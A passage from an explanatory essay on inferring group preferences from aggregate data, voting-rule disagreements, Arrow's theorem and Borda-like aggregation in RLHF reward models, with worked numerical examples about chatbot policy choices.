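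| Age makes no difference within a region | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 65% | 57% |
| The young approve less in both regions | 30% | 55% | 60% | 85% | 53% | 65% |

In the second row, young and older neighbours approve of alerts equally. Young users still approve slightly more overall, because more of them live in region B, where everyone likes alerts more. In the third row, young users approve 25 points less than their older neighbours. A developer who trusted the regression would conclude that the young were the strongest supporters of alerts, when they were the weakest.

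Adding regions doesn't remove the ambiguity because, as Tam Cho and Manski explain, each new region adds one equation and two more unknown rates. A good fit doesn't confirm the assumption either. Twenty regions could lie exactly on the line through A and B even if age made no difference within any of them, as long as approval among all users rose steadily with the share of young people.

An impossible estimate can show that the assumption is false, though. Kuriwaki and McCartan fitted a line to precinct totals for the 2020 presidential and House races in part of a Wisconsin congressional district. The line implied that 102 per cent of Donald Trump's voters had chosen the Republican candidate for the House.

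Goodman warned in 1953 that regressions on areas can't generally replace the study of individuals. He wrote that they can support conclusions about individuals only "in very special circumstances", but later users of the method were often less careful.

### King's method and the dispute about it

In *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997), the political scientist Gary King combined Goodman's regression with the bounds. The method can be drawn on a square, with approval among the young on the horizontal axis and approval among the rest on the vertical axis. Each region's true pair of rates must lie on a straight line set by its totals. Region A's line runs from 0 per cent for the young and 62.5 per cent for the rest to 100 per cent for the young and 37.5 per cent for the rest. Region B's line crosses it at 90 per cent for the young and 40 per cent for the rest, which is the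 result Goodman's regression gives.

With dozens of regions, the lines rarely cross at a single point. King therefore let the rates differ between regions but assumed that they cluster around one centre in a bell-shaped distribution, cut off at the edges of the square. Five numbers describe that distribution: two for its centre, two for its spread and one for how the two rates vary together. The method first finds the five numbers that best explain all the totals. It then estimates each region's rates from the part of the distribution that lies along that region's line, so every estimate stays within the bounds. Finally, it averages the regions' rates, giving more weight to regions where more of the group live.

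This gives estimates for every region, which Goodman's regression doesn't, and it never produces an impossible figure such as 102 per cent. But King's basic model assumes that groups' rates follow the same distribution in every region, whatever its age mix. That assumption is false if young people are keener on alerts where young people are more common. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that King's model therefore needs the same strong assumption as Goodman's regression to find the right answer. Under either method, a group's rate can vary between regions, provided that the variation is unrelated to how common the group is.

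David Freedman and other statisticians tested King's method on data where they knew the true answer. Their paper, *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (Freedman, Klein and colleagues, 1998), reported that the method's results were far from the truth, that ordinary regression gave similar estimates, and that the diagnostic checks King recommended were unreliable. Their "neighborhood model", a much cruder method, did better. It assumes that ethnicity makes no difference to how people vote within a precinct. If 100 of a precinct's 500 registered voters are Hispanic and a Hispanic candidate gets 90 votes, the model attributes 18 of them, a fifth, to Hispanic voters. The second row of the table above applies the same assumption to age.

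King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, replied that the reviewers had misunderstood the method and their own analyses, and had refused to share their data and software. According to McCue (1999), in *The Statistical Foundations of the "EI" Method*, the reviewers answered that King had refused first. McCue also argued that the method might improve estimates for single precincts but was unlikely to improve the estimate for a whole district, which is usually the one people want.

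The reviewers answered, in a piece reprinted in 2009 as *Rejoinder to King*, that the method works with some data sets and fails with others, and that its diagnostics don't distinguish probable successes from probable failures. King accepted part of this in a later defence, *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference* (2000), writing that the method is more robust than Goodman's regression but that how robust it is depends on the data. King maintained that users can often tell whether it is robust for their data, and that those who can't be comfortable with its assumptions should gather more information from outside the totals.

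So the two sides agreed that the method sometimes fails, but disagreed about whether its users would notice. That matters a lot in practice, because people who need the method don't have the true answer to check against. The neighborhood model's success shouldn't be given much weight either. Tam Cho and Manski note that its inventors used it to show that an analyst can get a definite answer from almost any assumption, and never proposed it as a serious way to estimate how people behave.

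### Newer tests and methods

Kuriwaki and McCartan ran a larger test in North Carolina, where public records list each registered voter's race and party. They combined 5.1 million records into totals for 2,465 precincts, used several methods to estimate party registration by race from those totals, and compared the estimates with the original records. The records showed that 19.5 per cent of white voters and 73.8 per cent of Black voters were registered as Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method estimated a gap of 72 points.

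All the methods they tried exaggerated the gap, partly because Black voters in mostly Black precincts were more likely to be Democrats than Black voters elsewhere. Those precincts have the most influence on the line, so the methods treated Black voters there as typical. The neighborhood model would probably have understated the gap, since it assumes there is no gap between Black and white voters in the same precinct.

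In a second test, with ballot records from 63 congressional districts, the methods underestimated how many people had voted for different parties for president and the House. In the Wisconsin example, 16 per cent of Joe Biden's voters chose the Republican for the House, but the line implied 9 per cent. People rarely split their votes in places where nearly everyone supports one party, and those places again have the most influence on the estimate. Estimates from chatbot ratings are likely to have similar errors, because young people in a university town may not feel the same way about parental alerts as young people in a town full of retired couples.

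One response is to compare only similar places. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (McCartan and Kuriwaki, 2025) gives precise conditions for this to work. Its main assumption, called coarsening at random, is that among areas with the same measured characteristics, a group's average answer is unrelated to the size of the group or the area's population. In the chatbot example, young users in two regions with similar incomes, education and population density would have to approve at the same average rate, even if one region had twice as many young users. This is easier to believe than Goodman's assumption, which doesn't account for these characteristics.

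The method fits a flexible regression that lets each group's rate depend on the measured characteristics, then uses a second set of weights to correct errors in the first step. In North Carolina, this cut the error in the estimated racial gap by six points, but the estimate was still too large.

Adjusting for more characteristics also has a drawback. If the share of students explains nearly all the variation in how many young users a region has, regions with the same share of students have almost the same age mix, so there is little difference in age left to compare.

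Researchers can't check the assumption directly, so McCartan and Kuriwaki also provide a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much an unmeasured characteristic could distort an estimate. In North Carolina, leaving out any of the measured characteristics would have shifted the estimated racial gap by less than ten points. Kuriwaki and McCartan therefore remained confident that the gap was real, although the estimate of its size was wrong. A developer could often be confident only about which group is keener, but that may be enough when a decision doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

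Other researchers accept a range instead of a single number and try to narrow it. In *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification*, Jiang, King and colleagues (2020) calculate bounds by allowing a group's rate to rise or fall in a straight line with the group's share of the population, which is a weaker assumption than Goodman's. They assembled 8,430 data sets in which the truth was known. Their rule for when to use the new bounds covered 88 per cent of the real data sets. In those, the new bounds were about 44 per cent narrower than Duncan and Davis's and contained the truth about 99 per cent of the time.

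Under weaker assumptions, totals can show very little about what groups and individuals want. Moon (2024), in *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model*, found very wide ranges of possible values in a real application, and concluded that researchers who have only aggregate data may need strong assumptions to get useful results. McCartan and Kuriwaki note that the ranges for different groups almost always overlap in practice, so they rarely show which group has the higher rate.

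Tam Cho and Manski recommend starting with the bounds and then adding assumptions one at a time, the most believable first. In the example with two regions, the bounds alone put approval among all young users between 37.5 and 100 per cent. Assuming that the young approve at least as much as their older neighbours in each region raises the lower limit to 65 per cent. The estimate of 90 per cent also requires assuming identical rates in both regions. A reader who rejects that last assumption can still use the lower limit of 65 per cent.

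### Using country averages to steer a model

Some researchers use survey averages to make a model's answers fit a country. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024), Yan Tao and colleagues compared answers from several of OpenAI's models with average survey responses from 107 countries and territories. They then told each model to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. For the newer models in the study, this brought the answers closer to the national average in 71 to 81 per cent of countries and territories.

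This shows that a prompt can move a model towards a national average, but not whether that average suits the people who live there. If 60 per cent of people in one country and 40 per cent in another of equal size want a chatbot to alert parents, a chatbot that follows each country's majority suits 60 per cent of people overall, while a single rule for both countries suits 50 per cent. Following each majority is a real improvement, but four in ten people still get behaviour they don't want. When answers lie on a scale, a model can match the average without matching anyone's answer, as it would by answering 5 out of 10 in a country where half the people answer 1 and the other half answer 9.

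Using differences between countries to predict differences between people is a worse mistake. *Mind the level*, a critique of two psychology studies that compared nations, points out that more religious countries had lower life satisfaction in one study's data, with a correlation of −0.50. But in studies of individuals, religious people tend to be more satisfied with their lives. A developer who used the national figures to guess how satisfied a religious user is with life would, on average, guess in the wrong direction.

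Country averages are better suited to choosing a default for a whole country. In that case the developer has to pick one setting for everyone, and the average or majority view at least describes the population that setting will apply to.

### Using demographic labels to predict annotators

Even if a developer learns exactly how many people in each group hold a view, it is still difficult to predict what a particular member thinks. If 55 per cent of younger annotators and 45 per cent of older ones call a comment offensive, a large enough study will clearly show that the groups differ. But someone who guesses each annotator's answer from their age will be right only 55 per cent of the time.

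Even a large gap between groups can be of limited help in guessing about individuals. In North Carolina, someone who guessed that no voter was a registered Democrat would be right about 68 per cent of the time. Someone who guessed that every Black voter was a registered Democrat and nobody else was would be right about 78 per cent of the time. The 54-point gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters improves the guesses by only ten points.

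Earlier research had found that social groups differ in what they consider toxic. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether knowing a person's groups helps predict that person's judgments. They took a model that predicted each annotator's labels for online comments and added components for the annotator's groups, such as age, gender and education. The additions didn't significantly improve the predictions. People in the same group evidently disagreed too much for their shared characteristics to help much.

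Those models were small by today's standards, and a large language model trained on a great deal of text about human societies might have done better. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and colleagues therefore trained large language models to predict individual people's judgments of texts in five tasks. Earlier work had found that models predicted poorly when researchers only described an annotator's demographics in the prompt. Training improved the predictions, but the researchers traced most of the improvement to the models learning how specific annotators behaved, and found that the models had learned little about how demographics relate to judgments.

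A demographic description can work this way because it can identify a single person. Four characteristics with four possible values each make 256 combinations. In a pool of 300 annotators, some combinations will belong to only one person, and a model can learn that a 62-year-old woman from one small group who has a doctorate rarely finds anything offensive. Because the model learned this from her alone, it might easily be wrong about the next woman who fits the description. Engineers can check whether a model has learned about groups or only about individuals by testing it on annotators whose judgments it has never seen.

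These results raise doubts about products and studies that replace real respondents with a model playing "a young woman" or "a conservative farmer". Demographics may still be useful elsewhere. Judging whether a comment is toxic is different from choosing a policy, and a label such as "parent of a teenager" might predict views on parental alerts much better than age or gender does. Demographic records also help a developer notice that hardly anyone over 60 has rated anything, even if the developer can't tell from them what a particular 60-year-old would have chosen.

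### What to collect

Ecological inference estimates what groups want when only totals are available. The simplest way to avoid needing it is to ask the same people for both their age and their view of alerts, so that approval among the young can be counted directly. With a random sample of about 400 young users, the margin of error is about five points. If 30 per cent of users are young, a survey of all users would need about 1,330 people to include that many, so it may be cheaper to recruit extra young people and give each of them less weight in the overall result.

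Even a small survey is more useful when combined with a reliable total, as King pointed out about voting data. Suppose the developer knows that 60 per cent of all users approve, and a survey finds 80 per cent approval among the young, give or take five points. Given the share of users who are young, approval among the rest must be 51 per cent, give or take about two points, although the survey never asked them. If the survey did include older users and found 75 per cent approval overall, compared with the known 60 per cent, it probably reached an unusual set of people.

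The table needs to include every combination of groups that someone will want to make claims about. If a company publishes one table of approval by age and another by country, readers still have to guess what young Brazilians think, even if they combine the two. The company should therefore decide which groups matter before it collects any data. For parental alerts, it would want to know who is a parent, who is a teenager and who lives with whom, and standard demographic questions may miss all three. Publishing the count for a combination with only a few people could expose them, so the company can publish only the larger cells and keep the full table for researchers.

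A developer collecting training data can give each annotator a code that links all their choices without revealing who they are. If the choices aren't linked, the developer can't tell how strongly each person cares or whether the same people are always in the minority. Linked choices can also help the developer tell whether a 70–30 split comes from annotators who are all torn or from two groups with firm, opposing views. The developer can show the same people the same pair of replies again some weeks later. Torn annotators, who each pick the more popular reply 70 per cent of the time, will repeat their first choice 58 per cent of the time, while those with firm views will nearly always repeat it.

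## When the collective ranking depends on the voting rule

Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings, so a developer can't determine what the public wants just from knowing how each person ranks every option. Suppose 100 people rank three ways for an assistant to handle contested questions, such as whether the state should ban abortion. The assistant could give a verdict, set out both sides or decline to answer.

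| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Verdict | Both sides | Decline |
| 35 | Decline | Both sides | Verdict |
| 25 | Both sides | Decline | Verdict |

Plurality voting counts only first choices, so the verdict wins with 40 votes. A runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those voters' next choice. Here the both-sides option is eliminated, its 25 votes go to declining, and declining beats the verdict by 60 to 40.

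The Borda count gives an option one point each time a person ranks another option below it, so here a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. Presenting both sides wins with 125 points, ahead of declining with 95 and the verdict with 80. It is also the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. It beats the verdict by 60 to 40 and declining by 65 to 35.

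A company could therefore cite a recognised voting rule to justify any of the three policies. The case for the verdict is weakest, because it loses both of its head-to-head votes. It wins under plurality only because the 60 people who rank it last split their first choices between the other two.

Something very similar happened in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. Kurt Wright would have won under plurality, and Bob Kiss won under the runoff rule the city used, but Andy Montroll would have beaten each of the other candidates head to head (Todd and Volić, 2026, *BallotRank*).

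### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1950 whether any rule for turning people's rankings into a collective ranking could meet a few modest conditions. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives the standard list of four:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a consistent collective ranking whatever rankings people submit. Consistent means that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
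- Pareto principle: if everybody ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on where anyone places C.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are three or more options. Plurality, for example, fails independence. If the 25 people in the table moved declining above both sides, declining would overtake the verdict by 60 first choices to 40, even though none of them had changed how they rank declining against the verdict.

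The proof works by shrinking a powerful group until one person is left. Call a group decisive if the collective ranking puts one option above another whenever all the group's members do. The whole public is decisive, by the Pareto principle. Now split any decisive group in two and suppose that people have these rankings:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half of the decisive group | Verdict | Both sides | Decline |
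| The other half | Both sides | Decline | Verdict |
| Everyone else | Decline | Verdict | Both sides |

Everyone in the decisive group prefers giving both sides to declining, so the collective ranking must too. If it also puts giving a verdict above declining, the half of the group that ranks the verdict first has prevailed against everybody else. If it doesn't, consistency requires it to put giving both sides above giving a verdict, and the other half has prevailed against everybody else. By independence, the half that prevailed would win that comparison wherever people ranked the third option. A short further argument shows that this half also decides every other pair of options, so it is decisive by itself. Repeating the split eventually leaves one person who is decisive alone, and that person is a dictator.

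If the three groups are the same size, these rankings produce a majority cycle. Two-thirds of people prefer the verdict to both sides, two-thirds prefer both sides to declining, and two-thirds prefer declining to the verdict. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) notes that Arrow's theorem formally generalises it. Head-to-head majority voting satisfies independence but can't always produce a consistent ranking.

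Conitzer and colleagues conclude from the literature on Arrow's theorem that a society must relax independence to avoid dictators and similar concentrations of power, and that many voting rules become available once it does.

### Tactical answers

Voting rules can also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. Under plurality, the 25 people who most want both sides get the verdict, their last choice. If they all name declining as their favourite, declining wins and they get their second choice. The verdict's 40 supporters have a similar reason under the runoff, because it picks declining, which they like least. If eight of them put both sides first, the verdict is eliminated and both sides wins.

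Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings, lets at least three options win and doesn't let one person dictate the result will sometimes give a voter a better result for lying about their ranking.

The theorem doesn't imply that voters usually gain by lying about their preferences. Under the Borda count, the 35 people who favour declining could try to lower the score of the both-sides answer by ranking it last. If they all did, the verdict would win with 115 points, the result they least want.

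Ratings have the same weakness. Conitzer and colleagues imagine an evaluator who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest answer produces an average of 5, but answering 0 lowers it to 4, closer to the evaluator's own 3. The median would be 6 either way. Using the median gives people no reason to exaggerate if they only want a collective rating close to their own.

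In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) consider tactical answers less of a concern when there are very many possible responses and the result is a scoring function rather than a single winner. That seems right for a paid annotator, who probably can't tell how one answer will affect a model. But a campaign group whose members join a public consultation on a chatbot's rules has more to gain and can coordinate its answers.

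### Riker's case against a popular will

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued that results like these mean votes can't reveal a popular will. The Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* summarises populism, as Riker meant it, as the view that the people's will ought to be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law.

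In *Can Populism Be Defended?*, Dowding (2006) separates two arguments in Riker's book. The first uses Arrow's theorem and the disagreement between voting rules to argue that there is no general will for a vote to discover. The second is that people can manipulate any rule, for example by voting tactically or controlling the order of votes. Because outsiders can't tell manipulated results from honest ones, Riker considered all results uninterpretable. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he wrote that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty". His alternative was a modest form of democracy in which elections let people remove their rulers but don't express a popular will.

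These conclusions go well beyond the theorems. In the example, 60 of the 100 people prefer both sides to a verdict, whichever voting rule is used. Arrow's theorem shows that every rule violates a condition for some set of rankings, so we also need to know how often such rankings occur. If all results were uninterpretable, a vote to remove an official wouldn't show that people wanted the official gone, which would also undermine Riker's alternative.

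According to Ingham (2013), the main reply to Riker has been to dispute his factual premise, and Gerry Mackie did so in the most detail. In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie re-examined the published examples of cycles and manipulation and concluded that nearly all of them were mistaken.

One of Riker's best-known examples was a 1956 bill to fund school construction in the United States. The House of Representatives adopted an amendment by Adam Clayton Powell that denied money to segregated schools, and then rejected the amended bill. Riker believed that the original bill would have passed. If so, majority preferences formed a cycle, in which a majority preferred the original bill to no bill, no bill to the amended bill, and the amended bill to the original. But the House never voted between the original bill and no bill, so the claim that there was a cycle depends on Riker's estimate of how members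 would have voted. Mackie rejected Riker's account of the vote, and in *Is Democracy Impossible?* also disputed his accounts of American politics before the Civil War, which treated the slavery issue as a product of manipulation.

### How often majorities form a cycle

Cycles can't occur when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed on a single line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the favourite of the person in the middle is then the Condorcet winner, although an exact tie is also possible with an even number of people. In the original example, the line runs from giving the verdict, through presenting both sides, to declining. Preferences are single-peaked because nobody ranks presenting both sides last, and it wins because it is the middle person's favourite.

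The condition rules out a cycle, but real preferences can depart from it without producing one. Voters who judge parties mostly by their left-right position may come close enough to meeting it to avoid a cycle.

The evidence was inconclusive for a long time. Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed a debate in which some researchers considered the paradox very relevant and others considered it practically irrelevant. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, examined surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, inferring each respondent's ranking from their ratings of up to nine parties or candidates. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but the cycle disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of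 voters.

Barbaro and Kurella also drew 10,000 new samples from each survey to check whether their results could be due to chance. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, no sample contained a cycle. Their method ranks parties that a respondent didn't rate at the bottom of that person's list. Filling in typical ratings instead made little difference.

Actual ballots give a similar picture. Todd and Volić counted how often they produced a Condorcet winner.

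| Votes | Number | Had a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked-choice elections in the United States | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

The online polls differ partly because they are small. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. Small groups tie more often, and a tie can prevent a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* cites figures from Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, showing that 83 per cent of non-political polls with at least ten votes had a Condorcet winner, compared with 98.8 per cent of those with at least 300.

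One of the two American exceptions was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. A common way to break such a cycle is to ignore the narrowest majority, which makes Hutchinson the winner. Hutchinson also won the official runoff.

So Riker was probably wrong to think that cycles are a widespread problem in elections. But the choice of rule still matters, because rules can disagree even when there is a Condorcet winner, as they did in Burlington. They disagreed again in Alaska's special congressional election of August 2022, where Nick Begich would have beaten each rival head to head but was eliminated first because he had the fewest first choices. Still, *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that the runoff rule almost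 always picked the Condorcet winner.

### Votes as evidence about a right answer

Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn gave a different reply to Riker in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986). On their epistemic reading, a vote is evidence about what would be best for the public, and it can be useful even though it is fallible. Two voting rules can disagree even when there is a right answer, just as two doctors can disagree about a real illness. A rule should be judged by whether it tends to find the right answer, and some rules may do so better than others.

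Suppose one ranking of the three policies in the original example really is best, and people are slightly more likely than not to put each pair in the right order, with independent errors. Each of the 100 people compares three pairs, which makes 300 comparisons. The ranking that puts both sides first, declining second and the verdict third agrees with 185 of those comparisons, more than any other ranking, so it is the most likely to be right.

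As with RLHF scores, this reading makes sense only if there is a right answer to find, but whether a company's software should pass judgment on abortion is mostly a question of values.

### Maskin's defence of the Borda count

Maskin accepts that there is good reason to want independence, because it stops losing options from splitting the vote. But the condition also makes a rule ignore useful evidence about how much people care. Suppose 45 people rank both sides first, the verdict second and declining last, and 55 rank declining first, both sides second and the verdict last. The Borda count picks both sides, by 145 points to 110 for declining. If the 45 swap their bottom two options, declining wins by 155 to 145, although nobody has changed which of those two they prefer.

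Arrow's independence condition forbids that change. Maskin thinks the change can be reasonable, because people who place the verdict between the other two options probably see a larger gap between those two. His weaker condition therefore requires the collective order of two options to stay the same only if each person keeps them in the same order, with the same number of options between them. Plurality and runoffs still violate this condition.

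Maskin then proved that the Borda count is the only rule that meets this weaker condition and several others. The rule must treat all people equally, treat all options equally and respond when an option rises in people's rankings. If separate groups each produce the same strict collective ranking, the top option must also stay on top when the groups vote together. Maskin also assumed that the rule has no sudden jumps and that the population is large enough to treat as continuous.

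The proof relies on symmetry. In Condorcet's cycle, each option is in the same position as the others, so a rule that treats people and options equally must declare a tie, as the Borda count does. Maskin uses such ties to work out how the rule must treat other sets of rankings.

*Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups with an extra condition. Dropping some of Maskin's conditions allows other rules, and Maskin credits Gabriel Gendler with a rule that violates only the condition about separate groups.

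Maskin's argument makes the Borda count a serious candidate, but developers have reasons to hesitate. In the example with 45 and 55 people, it initially rejects the majority's first choice. Inferring intensity from rankings also assumes we know nothing in advance about how the options relate. A developer who adds several reworded verdicts to the list can make the gap between the other two options look wider, even though no one cares more.

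### Does Arrow's theorem make alignment impossible?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) concludes from impossibility theorems that RLHF can't align an AI system with everyone. Mishra uses Arrow's theorem to argue that no unique voting rule lets a group train a model while respecting democratic norms. This is true in the sense that reasonable rules disagree and no rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions. But many rules, including the Borda count, treat annotators equally, so Arrow's theorem still leaves developers with democratic options.

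Mishra illustrates the disagreement with three responses. Thirty per cent of annotators rank them 1, 2, 3; 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1; and 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 2 wins under plurality, but response 1 wins a runoff by 55 to 45. The paper's text appears to swap these winners. The rankings also form a majority cycle, which makes the example less typical than it looks.

The stronger claim, that universal alignment by RLHF is impossible, relies on Amartya Sen's 1970 liberal paradox. Sen showed that a society can't always respect both the Pareto principle and a minimal form of personal liberty, in which at least two people each get to decide one private matter.

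For example, suppose Priya hates crude jokes and Tom likes them. A company could let its AI assistant tell them only to Priya, only to Tom or to neither. Priya would most like nobody to hear the jokes, but she would rather hear them herself than have Tom enjoy them. Tom would most like Priya to hear them, but he would rather hear them himself than have nobody hear them.

If Priya and Tom each decide about their own assistant, jokes for neither ranks above jokes for Priya, and jokes for Tom ranks above jokes for neither. But both of them prefer jokes for Priya to jokes for Tom, so the Pareto principle ranks jokes for Priya above jokes for Tom, and the options form a circle again.

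Mishra's example doesn't produce this conflict. In it, one annotator ranks three statements about a political party in the order 3, 1, 2, and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. The individual rights described in the paper put statement 2 above 3 and 3 above 1. This ranking is consistent and preserves the annotators' one shared preference, for statement 3 over statement 1.

Sen's theorem is sound, but it shows only that some sets of preferences cause a conflict, so it can't support Mishra's conclusion that any system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some way. The company in the example could solve its problem by letting Priya and Tom each choose their own setting. This breaks the Pareto principle only because each cares about what the other hears, and a company could reasonably ignore such wishes. This solution won't work when everyone must live with the same behaviour, or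 when one person's setting affects another, as parental alerts do.

These objections don't undermine Mishra's policy proposals. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model's training and limits. Mishra also recommends building models for narrower groups of users, which would reduce some conflicts but not those within a group.

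### How training differs from an election

Dai and Fleisig point out that voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of options and a fixed set of voters who rank all of them. In RLHF, each annotator sees only a few of an endless number of responses, and the reward model must also score new ones. Conditions designed for choosing one winner therefore need rewriting or may not apply. For example, the condition that the majority's first choice must win has no clear meaning when the aim is to score every possible response.

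They also warn against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that direct public input can't work, since the conditions a voting rule should meet depend on the decision. The aggregation problem remains, however. A reward model gives each response one score, and Halpern and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, standard training ranks responses much as the Borda count would.

Cycles could be more common among model responses than among parties, because a prompt can have many possible responses and people may judge them by accuracy, tone and length all at once. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, if there are no exact ties, a reward model can match every majority preference between responses only if there is no majority cycle. With three responses, about 6 per cent of the possible ways to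 divide annotators among the six rankings produce one. If at least three annotators rank *n* responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

$$1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

where *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are positive constants. A cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

Liu and colleagues proved a similar result for a model in which some responses are generally more popular than others. Each response has a weight λ, and a randomly chosen annotator prefers response *i* to response *j* with probability λ<sub>i</sub>/(λ<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>j</sub>). But the result keeps the number of annotators fixed while the number of responses grows. If the weights differ, most of a large enough group will almost certainly prefer the higher-weighted response in every pair, and there will be no cycle. Many of the predicted cycles therefore reflect the small panel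 rather than the wider public.

These results are about assumed rankings, so they don't show how often real annotators' preferences form cycles. A cycle may also be harmless. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats all three.

Training can hide a cycle at the top of the collective ranking. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes an experiment in which the population had cyclic preferences over colours. The model trained with RLHF always gave the same colour, and which colour was arbitrary. Someone who saw only the finished model could easily mistake that colour for the population's favourite.

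### Recomputing the result under several rules

A developer can check whether a result depends on the voting rule by applying several rules to the same answers. Plurality, a runoff, the Borda count and head-to-head majorities are a useful set because they use different parts of the rankings. If all four pick the same option, the developer can report that the result holds under all of them. If they disagree, the report should give each winner and the head-to-head totals, which readers can interpret without accepting any particular rule. In the original example, 60 people prefer the both-sides answer to a verdict, and 65 prefer it to declining.

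The voting rules a developer can apply depend on the data it collects. Totals for each pair of options are enough for the Borda count and head-to-head results, but plurality requires first choices, and a runoff may require full rankings. OpenAI had participants in its Model Spec survey rank four responses to each prompt, so it could run all four rules on their answers.

Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the respondents, as Barbaro and Kurella did, also helps. With only 100 people, the verdict's lead of five first choices over declining is fragile, and declining would tie with or overtake it in about 30 per cent of resamples. The both-sides answer would fail to beat the verdict head to head in only about 3 per cent.

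Developers should choose their main rule before they see the answers, because otherwise they can pick whichever rule gives the result they want. For a default that applies to everyone, the Condorcet winner is a good first choice if there is one, since no majority would vote to replace it with another option on the list. A developer can also defend using the Borda count because it partly reflects how strongly people hold their preferences, but should state that reason and report any majority that preferred another option to the Borda winner.

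Conitzer and colleagues propose making this choice an explicit part of training. A jury, rather than one evaluator, would rank the responses to a prompt. Engineers would combine the rankings with a stated rule and train the reward model on the result. They could then change the rule, retrain on the same rankings and see whether the assistant answers contested questions differently.

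## The voting rule built into training on ratings

Developers who train a chatbot on ratings rarely choose a voting rule, but standard training uses something close to the Borda count by default. The training can therefore favour a reply that loses a head-to-head vote.

Suppose 100 annotators judge three replies. Sixty rank them A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Standard training still gives B the highest score.

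### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Assume that annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, that there is unlimited data, and that the reward model can give each response any score. Write *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) for the share of people who prefer *y* to *z*, and σ for the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability. Training minimises the total penalty

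$$\sum_{y\neq z}P(y\succ z)\,\log\left(1+e^{-(r_y-r_z)}\right)$$

At the minimum, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference to the total, so the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For response *y*, this means

$$\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma(r_y-r_z)=\sum_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z)$$

The right side adds up the shares of people who prefer *y* to every other response, taken one at a time, and the left side adds up the model's predictions of those shares. The fitted model therefore matches every response's average win rate exactly, although it may get particular comparisons wrong.

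Counting a response against itself as half a win adds the same amount to both sides. The left side is then the predicted total for a response with score *r<sub>y</sub>* against the whole set, which rises with the score. So the response with the higher average win rate must have the higher score.

Average win rates are Borda counts on a different scale. In the example, the Borda counts are 120 for A, 140 for B and 40 for C. Dividing each by 200 (100 people times two opponents) gives average win rates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Solving the equations gives B a score 0.31 higher than A's, and A a score 1.24 higher than C's.

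| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first reply | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A's two predictions correctly average 60 per cent, but the model predicts the wrong winner between A and B. A developer who concluded from the scores that most people prefer B to A would be mistaken, even with perfect data.

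Halpern and colleagues trace the equation about win rates to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry later rediscovered it. These early versions assumed that the results followed the Bradley–Terry formula, as they might if each player had a fixed strength. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the ranking result for RLHF without that assumption. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't included in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or what instructions they received.

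### How the other options decide the winner

Nobody ranks C first, and everybody prefers B to C. Yet B scores higher than A only because it beats C by a wider margin than A does. If the developer removes C from the comparisons, only the 60–40 vote between A and B is left, and A scores higher.

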